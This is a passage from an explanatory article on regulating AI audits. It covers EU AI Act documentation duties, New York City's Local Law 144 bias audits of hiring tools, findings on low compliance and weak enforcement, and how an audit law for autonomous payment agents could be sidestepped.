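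The EU AI Act is more useful for this purpose. Since August 2025, it has required providers of new general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations. The refund agent's vendor would receive this documentation, so the bank should ask the vendor for it. If the provider warns that the model is unreliable at arithmetic over long conversations, for example, the bank can add such cases to its tests.

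### New York City's audit law

Making audits compulsory wouldn't guarantee that they take place. New York City requires them for hiring software under Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has checked it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

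The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in US employment law, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, which leaves employers a lot of room to decide that theirs doesn't count. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an employer that posted nothing is exempt or ignoring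 the law.

Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, but an employer with a worse result could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't apply to it. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

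A law requiring audits of autonomous payment agents could fail in the same way. If it covered only agents that pay without human approval, a bank could have a clerk click "approve" on every refund and declare its agent exempt. A law that covered every agent able to start a payment would be harder to avoid, and a public register of those agents would let outsiders see which ones had no audit.
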